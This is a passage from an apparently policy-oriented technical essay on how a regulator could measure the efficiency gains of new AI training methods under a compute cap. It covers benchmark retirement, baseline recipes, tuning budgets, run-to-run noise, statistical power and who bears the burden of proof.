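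However, if a compute cap is working, most models under it should fail tests of dangerous ability, and CEG can't be meaningfully measured against a baseline that scores zero. A regulator would have to test the skills that those abilities depend on, such as programming. Whether the mathematics method is restricted would then depend on whether mathematics counts as one of those skills, which is a judgement about risk that benchmark results can't settle. MIRI's exemption for specific applications raises the same question.

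The "any" rule should probably apply to a short list of such skills. A large gain in one of them would then count even if the average gain were small, and damaging the model's reading wouldn't offset it. The optimiser would still be lawful, as would any other method whose gains are broad but modest.

### Retiring tests and keeping them secret

Benchmarks can stop distinguishing between the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on 60 benchmarks with the uncertainty in the scores. They rated saturation high or very high on 29 of the benchmarks because the gap was so small relative to that uncertainty. These made up 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions took longer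 to saturate.

A regulator could keep a benchmark for longer than a company can, because a test that no longer separates the best models may still separate models trained with 10²² FLOP. But better methods would eventually raise scores under the cap too. On the ECI's S-shaped curve, a small increase in capability raises a score of 95% only about a fifth as much as a score of 50%. Epoch AI calculates its indices for specific fields only if a model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the relevant benchmarks. The law could use the same range and retire a test once the baseline, trained at the cap, scores above 95%.

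Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers to set such criteria in advance and to refresh the questions regularly. For a law, the regulator should also keep both the old and new tests in use for a period and measure some familiar methods on each. If a method has a gain of 1.3 on the old test and 1.8 on the new one, switching tests has in effect lowered the threshold, and the regulator should announce this so that no one breaks the law by accident.

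Private questions are less likely to leak into training data, and inventors can't tailor a method to avoid them. *How to pace the US frontier* recommends including some private benchmarks for this reason. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private test sets saturate more slowly, but their sample included only four, and saturation is a different problem from leaked answers.

The main drawback of secret tests is that researchers can't check their own work. A student who must not publish a method with a gain above 1.5 needs a way to measure that gain. The regulator could publish a practice version of each test and keep secret a second version with different wording and numbers, like the altered problems that exposed memorisation in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. If the two versions gave very different gains, the regulator would have reason to suspect contamination or tampering.

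Under a treaty between the United States and China, each side would also have to trust a test it can't see. Each could write half of the secret questions and deposit them with the treaty's technical body, which would run the test on both countries' models. If the body disclosed any questions to settle a dispute, it would replace them.

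## The baseline recipe and how it is updated

A measured gain also depends on which method the new one is compared with. The *baseline recipe* is the training method that the law designates for this comparison. A regulator has to specify the recipe in enough detail that two laboratories following it would get nearly the same model.

### Writing out a recipe

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline recipe to test changes to the transformer on equal terms. The baseline model has 1.2 billion parameters, and its description shows how much a regulator would have to specify.

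| Part of the recipe | What the baseline specifies |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 24 layers, each 2,048 units wide; 32 attention heads; SwiGLU activation; rotary position embeddings |
| Tokeniser | A vocabulary of 65,664 tokens |
| Data | One mixed English collection, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens, in a fixed order |
| Optimiser | AdamW, with two momentum settings (0.9 and 0.95) and a weight decay of 0.1, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero |
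| Learning-rate schedule | A rise to 0.0003 over 2,000 steps, then a gradual fall to a tenth of that |
| Other settings | A limit on unusually large updates; mostly 16-bit arithmetic |
| Permitted tuning | None for individual methods |

Even this careful description is inconsistent about the number of training tokens. It lists 44,000 training steps of about a million tokens each, which makes 46 billion tokens, but gives the total as 23 billion. An inconsistency like this in a law would leave the baseline's compute uncertain by a factor of two.

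Details that nobody thinks to list can matter too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined Sophia, an optimiser whose inventors had reported that it was twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. The inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. With shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models under half a billion parameters. A regulator should therefore publish the baseline as working code, with the written description as a guide.

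The recipe also has to cover a range of model sizes, because the best settings change with scale. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for comparing network designs, with baselines built from two open models, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3. Each baseline is a set of training runs at five compute levels from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Formulas fitted to these runs give the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text in each training step) for any model size and amount of text. A legal baseline would need something similar up to the compute cap, which in MIRI's draft is 10,000 times the compute of the largest of these runs.

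### What weak tuning does to a gain

Suppose the baseline, as written, needs *w* times as much compute as a well-tuned version of the same method. If *w* is the same at every scale, a new method with a gain of *g* over the tuned version has a gain of *g* × *w* over the written one. With *w* = 2, a threshold of 1.5 restricts every method with a *g* above 0.75, including some that are worse than existing good practice.

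A *w* of 2 is realistic. Many papers on new optimisers use OpenAI's published GPT-3 settings as their baseline. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe and trained a model of about 100 million parameters almost twice as fast. If gains were measured against the original recipe, a developer who made only this change would exceed the threshold without inventing anything.

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives to find out how much of the reported progress in optimisers came from weak baselines. They kept the architecture, tokeniser and source of training text the same, and varied model size from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and the amount of text from one to eight times the Chinchilla recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. For each optimiser they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats,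 and continued until no change met that threshold. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of text, then retuned only the settings most sensitive to scale for six more. For the largest model they mostly extrapolated the best settings from those twelve combinations.

In one example, adjusting AdamW's warm-up, batch size and limit on large updates lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263 nats. On the earlier illustrative baseline, with an exponent of 0.15, this drop corresponds to a gain of about 1.17.

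Wen and colleagues then estimated how much more text AdamW would need to match each rival at the same model size. This is the mirror form of the compute-equivalent gain, except that it holds model size constant and ignores the extra computation in each step, which good code can keep below 10%. The optimisers' inventors had mostly claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, but none exceeded 1.4 against the tuned AdamW. Optimisers that adjust whole matrices of parameters together, such as Muon and SOAP, did best on small models, but their speed-ups fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon no longer improved average scores on downstream tests. A law with a threshold of 1.5 would have restricted several of these optimisers if it relied on the published claims, but none if it relied on the tuned comparison.

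Researchers still disagree about whether the advantage shrinks with size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon, SOAP and a third optimiser, Shampoo, stay about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided the learning rate and weight decay follow suitable rules as the model grows. The same paper cites an earlier group that found Muon consistently twice as fast on models of similar size. Published estimates of Muon's speedup over AdamW at a little over a billion parameters are therefore 1.1, 1.4 and 2 times.

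The figure of 2 is probably due largely to a weak baseline. The gap between 1.1 and 1.4 seems to depend on how each group adjusted the settings for larger models, so the recipe has to include rules for adjusting them. Both of the lower figures would at least fall below a threshold of 1.5, whereas a threshold of 1.2 would separate them.

### Tuning both sides

*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune before they treat AdamW as a strong baseline, and recommends comparable tuning budgets for AdamW and the method it is compared with. Each method needs to be tuned separately, because the best settings can differ even between fairly similar optimisers. The best weight decay is about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, so a shared value would handicap one of them.

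An inventor who wanted to stay below the threshold could tamper with test data, or could tune the baseline thoroughly and neglect the new method. The regulator should therefore set the tuning procedure for both.

Wang and colleagues offer three levels of tuning that a regulator could adapt. The lowest reuses the baseline's settings for the new design and needs five runs, one for each compute level. At the middle level, researchers also try four to six model sizes at each compute level, for 20 to 30 runs. The highest adds a search over learning rate and batch size, which brings the total to 320 to 480 runs with the suggested grid of 16 combinations. The lowest level suits a small change to the baseline, but a radically different design could easily look worse than it is when tested with the baseline's settings.

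The most developed rules on tuning come from MLCommons' *AlgoPerf*, a competition that compares how quickly training algorithms reach fixed targets on the same hardware. Its results are in hours rather than compute-equivalent gains, but the organisers faced the same problem of fairness. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports on the first round, which had 18 entries and eight tasks, from translation to medical image reconstruction.

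Entrants competed under two sets of rules. Under *external tuning*, each entrant supplied one range of settings for all tasks. The organisers drew five combinations from it, counted the fastest, repeated this five times and took the median. Under *self-tuning*, an algorithm got no outside help, and any time it spent trying out settings counted as training time. The organisers tuned a separate baseline for each set of rules. The winner under external tuning, a version of Shampoo, was about 28% faster than its baseline. The only self-tuning entry to beat its baseline was Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no learning-rate schedule fixed in advance and was about 8% faster.

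Schedule-Free AdamW also won the latest round, described in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026). The round had 13 entries and nine tasks, and used only the self-tuning rules. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, a newer optimiser. Its distinctive feature was set to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the longest task lasted only about 113,000, so the feature had little effect and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version in which the feature took effect came twelfth. A regulator who relied on the entry's name would have credited the runner-up's result to a new optimiser instead of good tuning.

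The same report shows how much the tuning rule can affect a comparison. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for Muon and 100 for NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, and scored them by speed.

| Permitted tuning | Muon | NAdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each task | 1.97 | 1.51 |
| One combination for all nine tasks | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Muon is about 30% better under the first rule and slightly worse under the second. The first rule is more relevant to a research restriction, because a developer about to train one large model for a month would tune for that model. The law would still have to limit the number of trials. The number of runs needed for a reliable comparison is a separate statistical question.

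### Gains that depend on the surrounding code

Some gains disappear when other people try to reproduce them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in a single codebase and tested them against a 223-million-parameter baseline, keeping the training settings almost entirely fixed. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were minor (a different activation function, for example), made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

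Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. To see whether fixed settings were to blame, they also tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the best still had a higher loss than the baseline (2.265 versus 2.182).

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes, scoring the models on 12 tests of ability. Only two changes gave an improvement that remained statistically significant after a strict correction, and one of those made training collapse when the team scaled up to 3 billion parameters.

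For a regulator, these results are reassuring about false alarms, since many claimed gains would shrink in an official test, but the test could also miss a real gain. Narang and colleagues argued that a truly useful improvement shouldn't need special settings. That is a sensible standard for choosing what to adopt, but a developer trying to get the most out of a compute cap needs a method to work only in its own code. When the official test finds no gain and the inventor has reported a large one, the regulator should also run the baseline in the inventor's code.

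### Five years under three designs

Methods keep improving, so the law must also say whether the baseline changes over time. The table below assumes that researchers find one new method a year and measure its gain over the best lawful practice at the time. It also assumes that the threshold is 1.5, everyone obeys the law, every permitted method comes into general use, and gains multiply. A *frozen* baseline keeps the original recipe, while a *rolling* baseline adds each permitted method. The last column shows how far practice under the rolling rule has moved from the original recipe.

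| Year | Gain over current practice | Measured against frozen baseline | Measured against rolling baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.30, allowed | 1.3, allowed | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.82, restricted | 1.4, allowed | 1.82 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.56, restricted | 1.2, allowed | 2.18 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.34, restricted | 1.8, restricted | 2.18 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.82, restricted | 1.4, allowed | 3.06 |

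With the frozen baseline, the first method uses up most of the allowance. After that, the law restricts any method with a further gain above 1.5 / 1.3, or about 1.15, so it limits all future progress combined to a gain of 1.5. Some supporters of a compute cap might want that, but nearly all serious work on training methods would then exceed the threshold, and the measurement would no longer separate modest work from breakthroughs.

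The frozen baseline works even less well if exceeding the threshold leads only to supervision. All five methods would then come into use, and common practice would be 5.5 times as efficient as the frozen recipe. A laboratory that only followed common practice would need a supervisor, because its measured gain would be 5.5.

The rolling baseline blocks only the fourth method, the one that stands out. Lawful practice still becomes about three times as efficient, although no permitted method had a measured gain above 1.4. If the initial headroom was 100, these four ordinary years use up 24% of it on a logarithmic scale, and nothing in the rule records the loss. The ArchSpace platform works much like this, since a design that passes review can become a new baseline. That suits a project meant to advance the field but is a poor fit for a law meant to slow it.

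A third design uses both baselines. The regulator tests each new method against current practice, as with the rolling baseline, but also compares current practice with the frozen recipe every year. The verdicts are the same as in the rolling column, and the regulator also knows the total accumulated gain. It could offset a total of 3.06 by lowering the cap from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or the law could limit accumulated gain.

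Measuring the running total directly would be better than multiplying the yearly results. If each of the four permitted gains were overstated by 5%, their product would be 22% too high. With the saving form, the regulator can check the total directly by training a model using current practice, with only about a third of the reference compute, and seeing whether it matches the model that the frozen recipe produced. The regulator should also keep that original model so that, when a benchmark saturates, it can score the model on the replacement benchmark without retraining it.

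A harder case arises if someone discovers in year three that the frozen recipe always had a poor learning rate. If developers already used a better one when the law came into force, the recipe did not match existing practice, and the regulator should correct it and reduce the running total. If nobody knew of a better one, the discovery lets everyone train better models under the cap and should count as progress.

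### Who writes the recipe

A baseline is supposed to represent good current practice, but the companies with the best practice keep it secret. Wang and colleagues complain that reports on new models rarely explain which ideas worked, which ones the developers abandoned, and why. A regulator who relied on public recipes would probably choose something like OLMo 3. If a leading company's private recipe were 2.5 times as efficient as that baseline, its routine work would exceed a threshold of 1.5 as soon as the rule took effect.

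The regulator could ask each company to deposit its recipe in confidence. Scher and colleagues propose something similar in MIRI's draft agreement, though for another purpose. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the technical body would receive supervised access to all the code and data, with logs of who saw what and safeguards against copying. It would therefore gradually learn the best recipes in use. Companies would have a reason to disclose everything, because a stronger baseline makes the measured gain from their later work smaller. They would also have a reason to rush new methods into use before the starting date, while those methods still count as existing practice.

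Few people outside the leading companies could write a strong recipe, and those inside have an interest in the result. MLCommons faced a milder version of this conflict and made the chairs of the AlgoPerf working group and their organisations ineligible for prize money. A regulator could similarly bar anyone whose method is under review from working on the baseline.

Publishing a strong official recipe would spread capability. If the recipe were three times as efficient as what most developers use, publishing it would help them as much as tripling their compute. It would also help anyone breaking the law in secret. The 18-day run on 16 H100s mentioned earlier could produce an equally good model in six days. Scher lists preventing the spread of AI algorithms and data among the measures that could support a research ban, and publishing an efficient recipe would undermine that measure.

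One compromise is to publish a baseline built only from public methods, along with a factor for converting gains over that baseline into gains over the best confidential recipe. Suppose the regulator privately finds that the confidential recipe has a gain of 2.4 over the public one. A student whose method has a gain of 3.0 over the public recipe could then estimate a gain of 3.0 / 2.4, or 1.25, over the confidential one. The estimate would be wrong if the student had rediscovered one of the secret techniques, since the true gain would then be about 1.0. The regulator might still want to stop publication in that case, because the technique would be new to everyone else. Competitors would also learn from the factor how much improvement is possible, though not how to achieve it.

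### MIRI's whitelist

The *AI Technique Whitelist* in MIRI's draft is also an official list of training methods, but it specifies the only techniques allowed in training runs above 10²² FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check the code, and either side can refuse approval. The whitelist doesn't apply below 10²² FLOP, but the ban on research still does.

Inspectors applying the whitelist don't measure gains. They would reject an unlisted optimiser and treat it as evidence of restricted research, even if it were no better than AdamW. This makes the check fast and avoids most of the problems of tuning and statistics. But a developer who finds a much better learning rate for AdamW is still using a listed optimiser. The near-doubling of speed that Wen and colleagues got from the GPT-3 recipe would probably pass, unless the list also specified settings. The draft doesn't say how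 detailed the list's entries should be.

The technical body can add techniques to the whitelist, and each addition may raise what developers can achieve under the cap. Without measurement, the whitelist would have the same weakness as a rolling baseline. The body could avoid this by measuring each technique's gain before admitting it and adding the result to the running total. Most training runs would need only the quick check of the code, and the body would run the more demanding comparison with a tuned baseline once per technique.

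## Noise, tuning effort and statistical power

Two training runs that follow the same recipe with the same compute still produce slightly different models, so a small measured gain may be luck. Repeating the runs reduces the role of luck, but the number of runs needed rises steeply as the gain gets smaller, and repetition doesn't correct for a badly tuned baseline.

### Why identical runs differ

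Training starts from random parameters and goes through the text in a random order. Both depend on a *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, so researchers usually measure the variation between runs by changing only the seed. Even a fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical results, because chips round numbers, which makes a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change between runs.

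In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured these causes separately on five tasks, such as recognising images and classifying sentences. They varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 200 models for each. The largest source was the split of the data into training and test examples. Initial parameters generally caused less than half as much variance as the split, and about as much as the order of the data. Repeated searches for good settings found different ones, which added about as much variance as the initial parameters. Results also differed between models of graphics chip, and on one task they never repeated exactly, even with every seed fixed. A regulator should therefore train the baseline and the new method on the same hardware and software.

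For language models, the choice of test examples matters less because held-out text is plentiful. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a model of about 50 million parameters with five seeds and found a standard deviation in loss of 0.0027 nats. The limited test text (0.84 billion tokens) accounted for only about 0.0006 nats of that. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaged the predictions of several models that differed only in their seeds, which helps because the models make different errors. Varying only the initial parameters or only the data order gave most of the benefit of varying both, so fixing just one probably leaves much of the variation.

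### Measured variation in loss and scores

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough recent measurements in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, training nearly every configuration three times. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) did the same for four optimisers on a smaller model.

| Source | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Standard deviation of loss (nats) |
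|---|---|---|---|
| *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* | 125 million | About 2.5 billion | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50 million | 6 billion | 0.0027 |
| Hu and colleagues | 360 million | 14 to 55 billion | 0.0004 to 0.0014 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.3 billion | About 51 billion | 0.0001 to 0.0005 |

The variation seems to shrink as models and datasets grow, though the studies differ in too many ways to show this clearly. Ajroldi and colleagues also found up to three times as much variation with higher learning rates or smaller batches. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on a method for training across many machines, cites deviations of up to 0.011 nats in related work on models with 134 million parameters. For the largest model that Hu and colleagues repeated, with 3.1 billion parameters, three runs of one recipe finished at 2.0242, 2.0235 and 2.0240 nats. Each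 run used about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/400 of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap.

Deviations are this small only on text like the training data. Hu and colleagues trained models on C4, a collection of web pages that has little program code because it excludes any page containing a curly bracket. Three 360-million-parameter models that differed only in their seeds were within 0.0016 nats of each other on C4, but they differed by 0.078 nats on program code and 0.100 on scientific papers. On the illustrative baseline, a difference of 0.100 nats is a gain of about 1.6, so with a threshold of 1.5 the law could restrict a method that differs from the baseline only in its seed. The regulator therefore has to either use reference text that resembles the baseline's training data or average over many runs.

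Benchmark scores vary more than loss does, and some benchmarks vary more than others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the data order fixed, although one common-sense test stayed fairly stable. Averages across tests are steadier than scores on single tests. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline's average score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds, and the new method added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, however, the method's effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

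Error bars on benchmark scores usually reflect only the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a model repeatedly with different seeds, found that the variance from training was about twice as large. Repeating full runs is expensive, but the last few saved versions of a single run can give a rough idea of the noise. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters each and found that benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between seeds also fluctuated a lot across those last versions. A regulator could use these fluctuations to choose steady benchmarks before repeating any runs.

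### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that each method gets *n* training runs and the regulator compares the average losses. (Statisticians call each group of runs an *arm*.) The number of runs per arm is

*n* = 2(*z*ₐ + *z*_b)² *s*² / *d*²

where

- *d* is the difference in loss that the test should be able to detect;
- *s* is the standard deviation of loss between runs of the same method;
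- *z*ₐ sets the rate of false alarms. It is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for an improvement and wrongly finds one in 5% of cases where none exists;
- *z*_b sets the *statistical power*, the probability that the test detects a difference of size *d* when it exists. It is 0.842 for a power of 80%.

If one method is noisier than the other, the sum of the two variances replaces 2*s*².

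In the running example, a gain of 1.05 lowers the loss by 0.011 nats. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.005 nats, detecting that gain takes about 3 runs per arm. A gain of 1.01 lowers the loss by only 0.0022 nats, and detecting it takes about 62 runs per arm, because a difference one fifth the size needs about 25 times as many runs. Distinguishing a true gain of 1.06 from a threshold of 1.05 takes about 70 runs per arm.

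The assumed deviation of 0.005 is within the range reported for small models, but Hu and colleagues measured a value closer to 0.001 at 360 million parameters. Changing only the deviation would be too optimistic, because the same gain also produces a smaller difference in loss in their model. Doubling the number of training steps lowered their model's loss by 0.062 nats, whereas doubling the baseline's compute in the running example lowers the loss by 0.15. The last column below uses both measured numbers and treats extra steps as extra compute.

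| Comparison | Running example, *s* = 0.005 | Running example, *s* = 0.001 | Measured slope, *s* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1.05 against no gain | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain of 1.01 against no gain | 62 | 3 | 16 |
| Gain of 1.06 against a threshold of 1.05 | 70 | 3 | 18 |

Longer training doesn't necessarily make gains easier to detect, because the loss curve also flattens. One constraint that Hu and colleagues tested raised the loss by 0.0052 nats in their shortest runs and by 0.0024 nats in their longest, yet at both lengths making up the difference would have taken 5% to 6% more steps.

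The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for small *n*. A regulator with three runs per arm also has to estimate the standard deviation from those few runs, which lowers the power in the first case from about 85% to about 70%. Reaching 80% then takes a fourth run per arm. A result of *n* = 1 makes sense only if earlier work has established the standard deviation.

The formula also doesn't account for runs that go badly wrong. *PolyPythias* (2025), which trained models of five sizes with ten seeds each, found training largely stable, with some exceptions. For one unstable configuration, Hu and colleagues averaged the two runs that succeeded and noted that the third had failed. That is reasonable in a paper that discloses the failure, but a legal test should specify in advance how to treat failed runs, since dropping them hides a drawback of the method.

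At the compute cap, 62 runs per arm would be impractical, because one run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about a month on 1,000 H100s and 124 of them would take more than ten years. Reusing a large set of baseline runs would help, since the number of new runs needed for each method would fall from 62 towards 31. But every comparison would then use the same baseline average, so if the baseline runs scored slightly too high by chance, all new methods would look worse than they are.

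A threshold of 1.5 is much easier to apply. In the pass-or-fail test described earlier, the new method gets two thirds of the baseline's compute, and the number of runs needed depends on the ratio between the true gain and the threshold. With a deviation of 0.005, recognising a gain of 1.6 as above the threshold takes 2 runs per arm, a gain of 1.55 takes 6, and a gain of 1.51 takes 139. Random variation is a modest problem for a law aimed at large gains, except when the true gain is very close to the threshold. It would make enforcement by measurement nearly impossible for a law with no minimum gain, such as the draft in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

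### Tuning errors that repetition cannot remove

Suppose a regulator searches once for good settings for each method, then trains each method 100 times with different seeds. The average losses will be very precise. But if the search happened to find poor settings for the baseline, all 100 baseline runs will use them.

Bouthillier and colleagues express this as a formula. If a single run has variance *V* and runs that share the same tuning have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average of *k* runs is

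*V*/*k* + *ρV*(*k* − 1)/*k*

The first term vanishes as *k* grows, and the second approaches *ρV*. In their experiments, averaging any number of runs that differed only in their initial parameters gave an estimate no more precise than averaging about two runs that each had their own search. Also varying the data split and other sources of randomness made the estimate much more precise, and took about a fiftieth of the compute needed to repeat the whole search.

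Hu and colleagues compared a new method for language models with a reference method at 1.3 billion parameters. Three runs of the new method finished with losses of 2.1832, 2.1834 and 2.1832 nats, on average 0.001 below the reference. The researchers then tuned one of the reference method's learning rates, which they had previously left at its default. This improved the reference by 0.0015 nats and turned the new method's small lead into a small deficit. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the improvement from tuning was many times larger than the variation between the new method's three runs, and repeating the runs would not have revealed it.

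Low numerical precision can weaken a baseline in the same way. The released code for POET, a training method from 2025, stores the AdamW baseline's parameters as 16-bit numbers. When Hu and colleagues switched to 32-bit storage, AdamW's loss fell by 0.149 nats, which is equivalent to doubling compute on the illustrative baseline. POET also improved, but by less, so its lead shrank from 0.031 nats to 0.009. On the illustrative baseline, its gain fell from 1.15 to 1.04.

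#### Gain as a function of tuning budget

Equal tuning budgets remove an obvious source of unfairness, but the measured gain still depends on their size. Lourie and colleagues estimate that after *M* trials with randomly chosen settings, the expected distance from the best possible loss shrinks as *M*^(−2/*γ*), where *γ* is the effective number of settings that matter. A method with a larger number of sensitive settings therefore improves more slowly as the search continues.

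The next table applies this rule to an invented case in which the baseline has two settings that matter and the new method has four. Both start equally far from their best losses, and the gain would be 1.38 with unlimited tuning.

| Trials for the baseline | 4 trials for the new method | 32 trials | 256 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.14 | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 1.32 |

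The same method seems to perform worse than the baseline if only the baseline is thoroughly tuned, but exceeds a threshold of 1.5 if only the new method is. With equal tuning budgets, the gain rises from 1.14 to 1.32 as the budget grows. A test report should therefore give the gain at several equal budgets, along with the number of trials and the range of settings, and the law should specify which budget determines whether the method is restricted. If the gain is still rising steeply at that budget, the regulator should extend the search before clearing the method.

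Small test runs need the most tuning. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came reasonably close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A series of test runs at increasing scale should therefore include many trials at the smallest scales, where each trial takes little compute, and fewer near the cap.

Researchers have to choose between repeating runs and tuning. *SPICE*, for example, runs each configuration with one seed and uses the remaining compute for tuning. With a threshold of 1.5, tuning is probably the right priority for a regulator too. In the running example, random variation shifts the gain measured from a single pair of runs by about 3%, while Wen and colleagues nearly doubled the speed of a standard baseline by changing its learning rate.

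### Many tests and inflated gains

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If a regulator tests 20 useless methods, the chance that at least one appears to produce a gain is 64%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the permitted rate for each is 0.25%, and detecting a gain of 1.01 in the running example takes 133 runs per arm instead of 62.

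Borderline findings often lose significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Hu and colleagues compared two versions of their constraint with the reference at three training lengths, making six comparisons. The stronger version was significantly worse than the reference at every length before the correction, but only at the two longer ones after it. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) trained a 170-million-parameter model with ten seeds and found a modest improvement with a *p*-value of 0.034, meaning that luck alone would produce a result at least that strong 3.4% of the time. That passes a 5% test but would fail after correction if it were one of two comparisons.

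It is unclear which tests a regulator should group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. If it corrected for every method submitted in a year, the verdict on one method would depend on how many others were submitted. It makes more sense to correct for all the tests of one method. This correction matters for the "any" rule recommended earlier, under which a large gain on one benchmark is enough. Without it, a method exactly at the threshold on five independent benchmarks, each tested at the 5% level, would have a 23% chance of a false alarm on at least one.

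Selection also inflates the size of gains. With one run per arm in the running example, a measured gain must exceed about 1.05 to be statistically significant. A method with a true gain of 1.01 reaches that level about 9% of the time, and the reported improvement is then at least five times the true one. Reporting only the best of many attempts has a similar effect. If an inventor tries 100 useless variations once each, the best will typically show a gain of about 1.06 over an average baseline run.

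The remedy is to choose the method first, then measure it again with new seeds and base the verdict only on the new runs. The regulator should also fix the number of runs beforehand, because anyone who can keep adding runs until the result looks right will eventually get a false positive or a false negative. Gains included in the running total described in the previous section also need fresh measurements, or the overestimates will compound.

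### Who has to prove the gain

Statistical tests usually assume that there is no effect unless the evidence against that assumption is strong. Lawmakers have to choose what to assume when the evidence is unclear. They could require the regulator to prove that a gain exceeds 1.5, require the inventor to prove that it doesn't, or follow the best estimate. The table shows how often each rule would restrict a method, using the running example with three runs per arm, a known standard deviation of 0.005 nats and a 5% error rate for the side that has the burden of proof.

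| True gain | Regulator must prove it exceeds 1.5 | Best estimate decides | Inventor must prove it is below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% |
| 1.45 | Under 1% | 3% | 41% |
| 1.50 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 1.55 | 56% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 1.60 | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The effective threshold depends on who bears the burden of proof. In this example, the regulator has to measure a gain above about 1.55 to restrict a method, while an inventor has to measure one below about 1.46 to clear it. With fewer or noisier runs, the gap between the two figures widens.

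The burden of proof also determines who benefits from poor evidence. If the regulator carries it, an inventor gains from a small, noisy test, even without deliberately understating the result. If the inventor carries it, a noisy test leads to restriction, so the inventor has a reason to measure carefully. But then the work of inventors who can't afford good measurements is restricted by default, and universities would be hit hardest by the cost of testing at the cap.

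The inventor should probably bear the burden of proof before publication, because a later test can correct a false alarm that delays useful work, but once a missed method spreads, no one can recall it. This burden would be light for most methods. Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found that most published changes to the transformer gave little or no benefit, and it is easy to show that a gain near 1.0 is below 1.5. The regulator should bear the burden when it wants to punish someone for past work, because 1 in 20 is a high error rate for convicting the innocent.

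For a fixed number of runs, reducing false alarms increases misses. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated several ways of deciding whether one method beats another. Comparing single runs gave false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs but requiring a difference as large as a typical published improvement cut false alarms below 5% and raised misses to about 90%. Their own test, which checks whether one method would beat the other in at least three quarters of paired runs, gave about 5% false alarms and 30% misses. A regulator who cared more about misses could tolerate 20% false alarms in a first screening and then retest the flagged methods. The screening would need fewer than half as many runs as a test with 5% false alarms and the same power.

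#### A grey band around the threshold

A single threshold gives nearly identical methods opposite treatment, and the runs needed to tell them apart can cost far more than the distinction is worth. The law could instead set a grey band, for example from 1.4 to 1.6. It would allow methods that measure below the band, ban those above it, and put those inside it in the supervised Controlled class from the treaty drafts. With three runs per arm, a method with a true gain of 1.5 would then have less than one chance in a thousand of being either allowed outright or banned.

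The band replaces one sharp threshold with two. A method with a true gain of 1.6, the upper threshold, still has an even chance of being banned, though if it isn't, it is now supervised instead of unrestricted. Companies would soon treat 1.6 as the real limit, so lawmakers should choose it as carefully as they would a single threshold.

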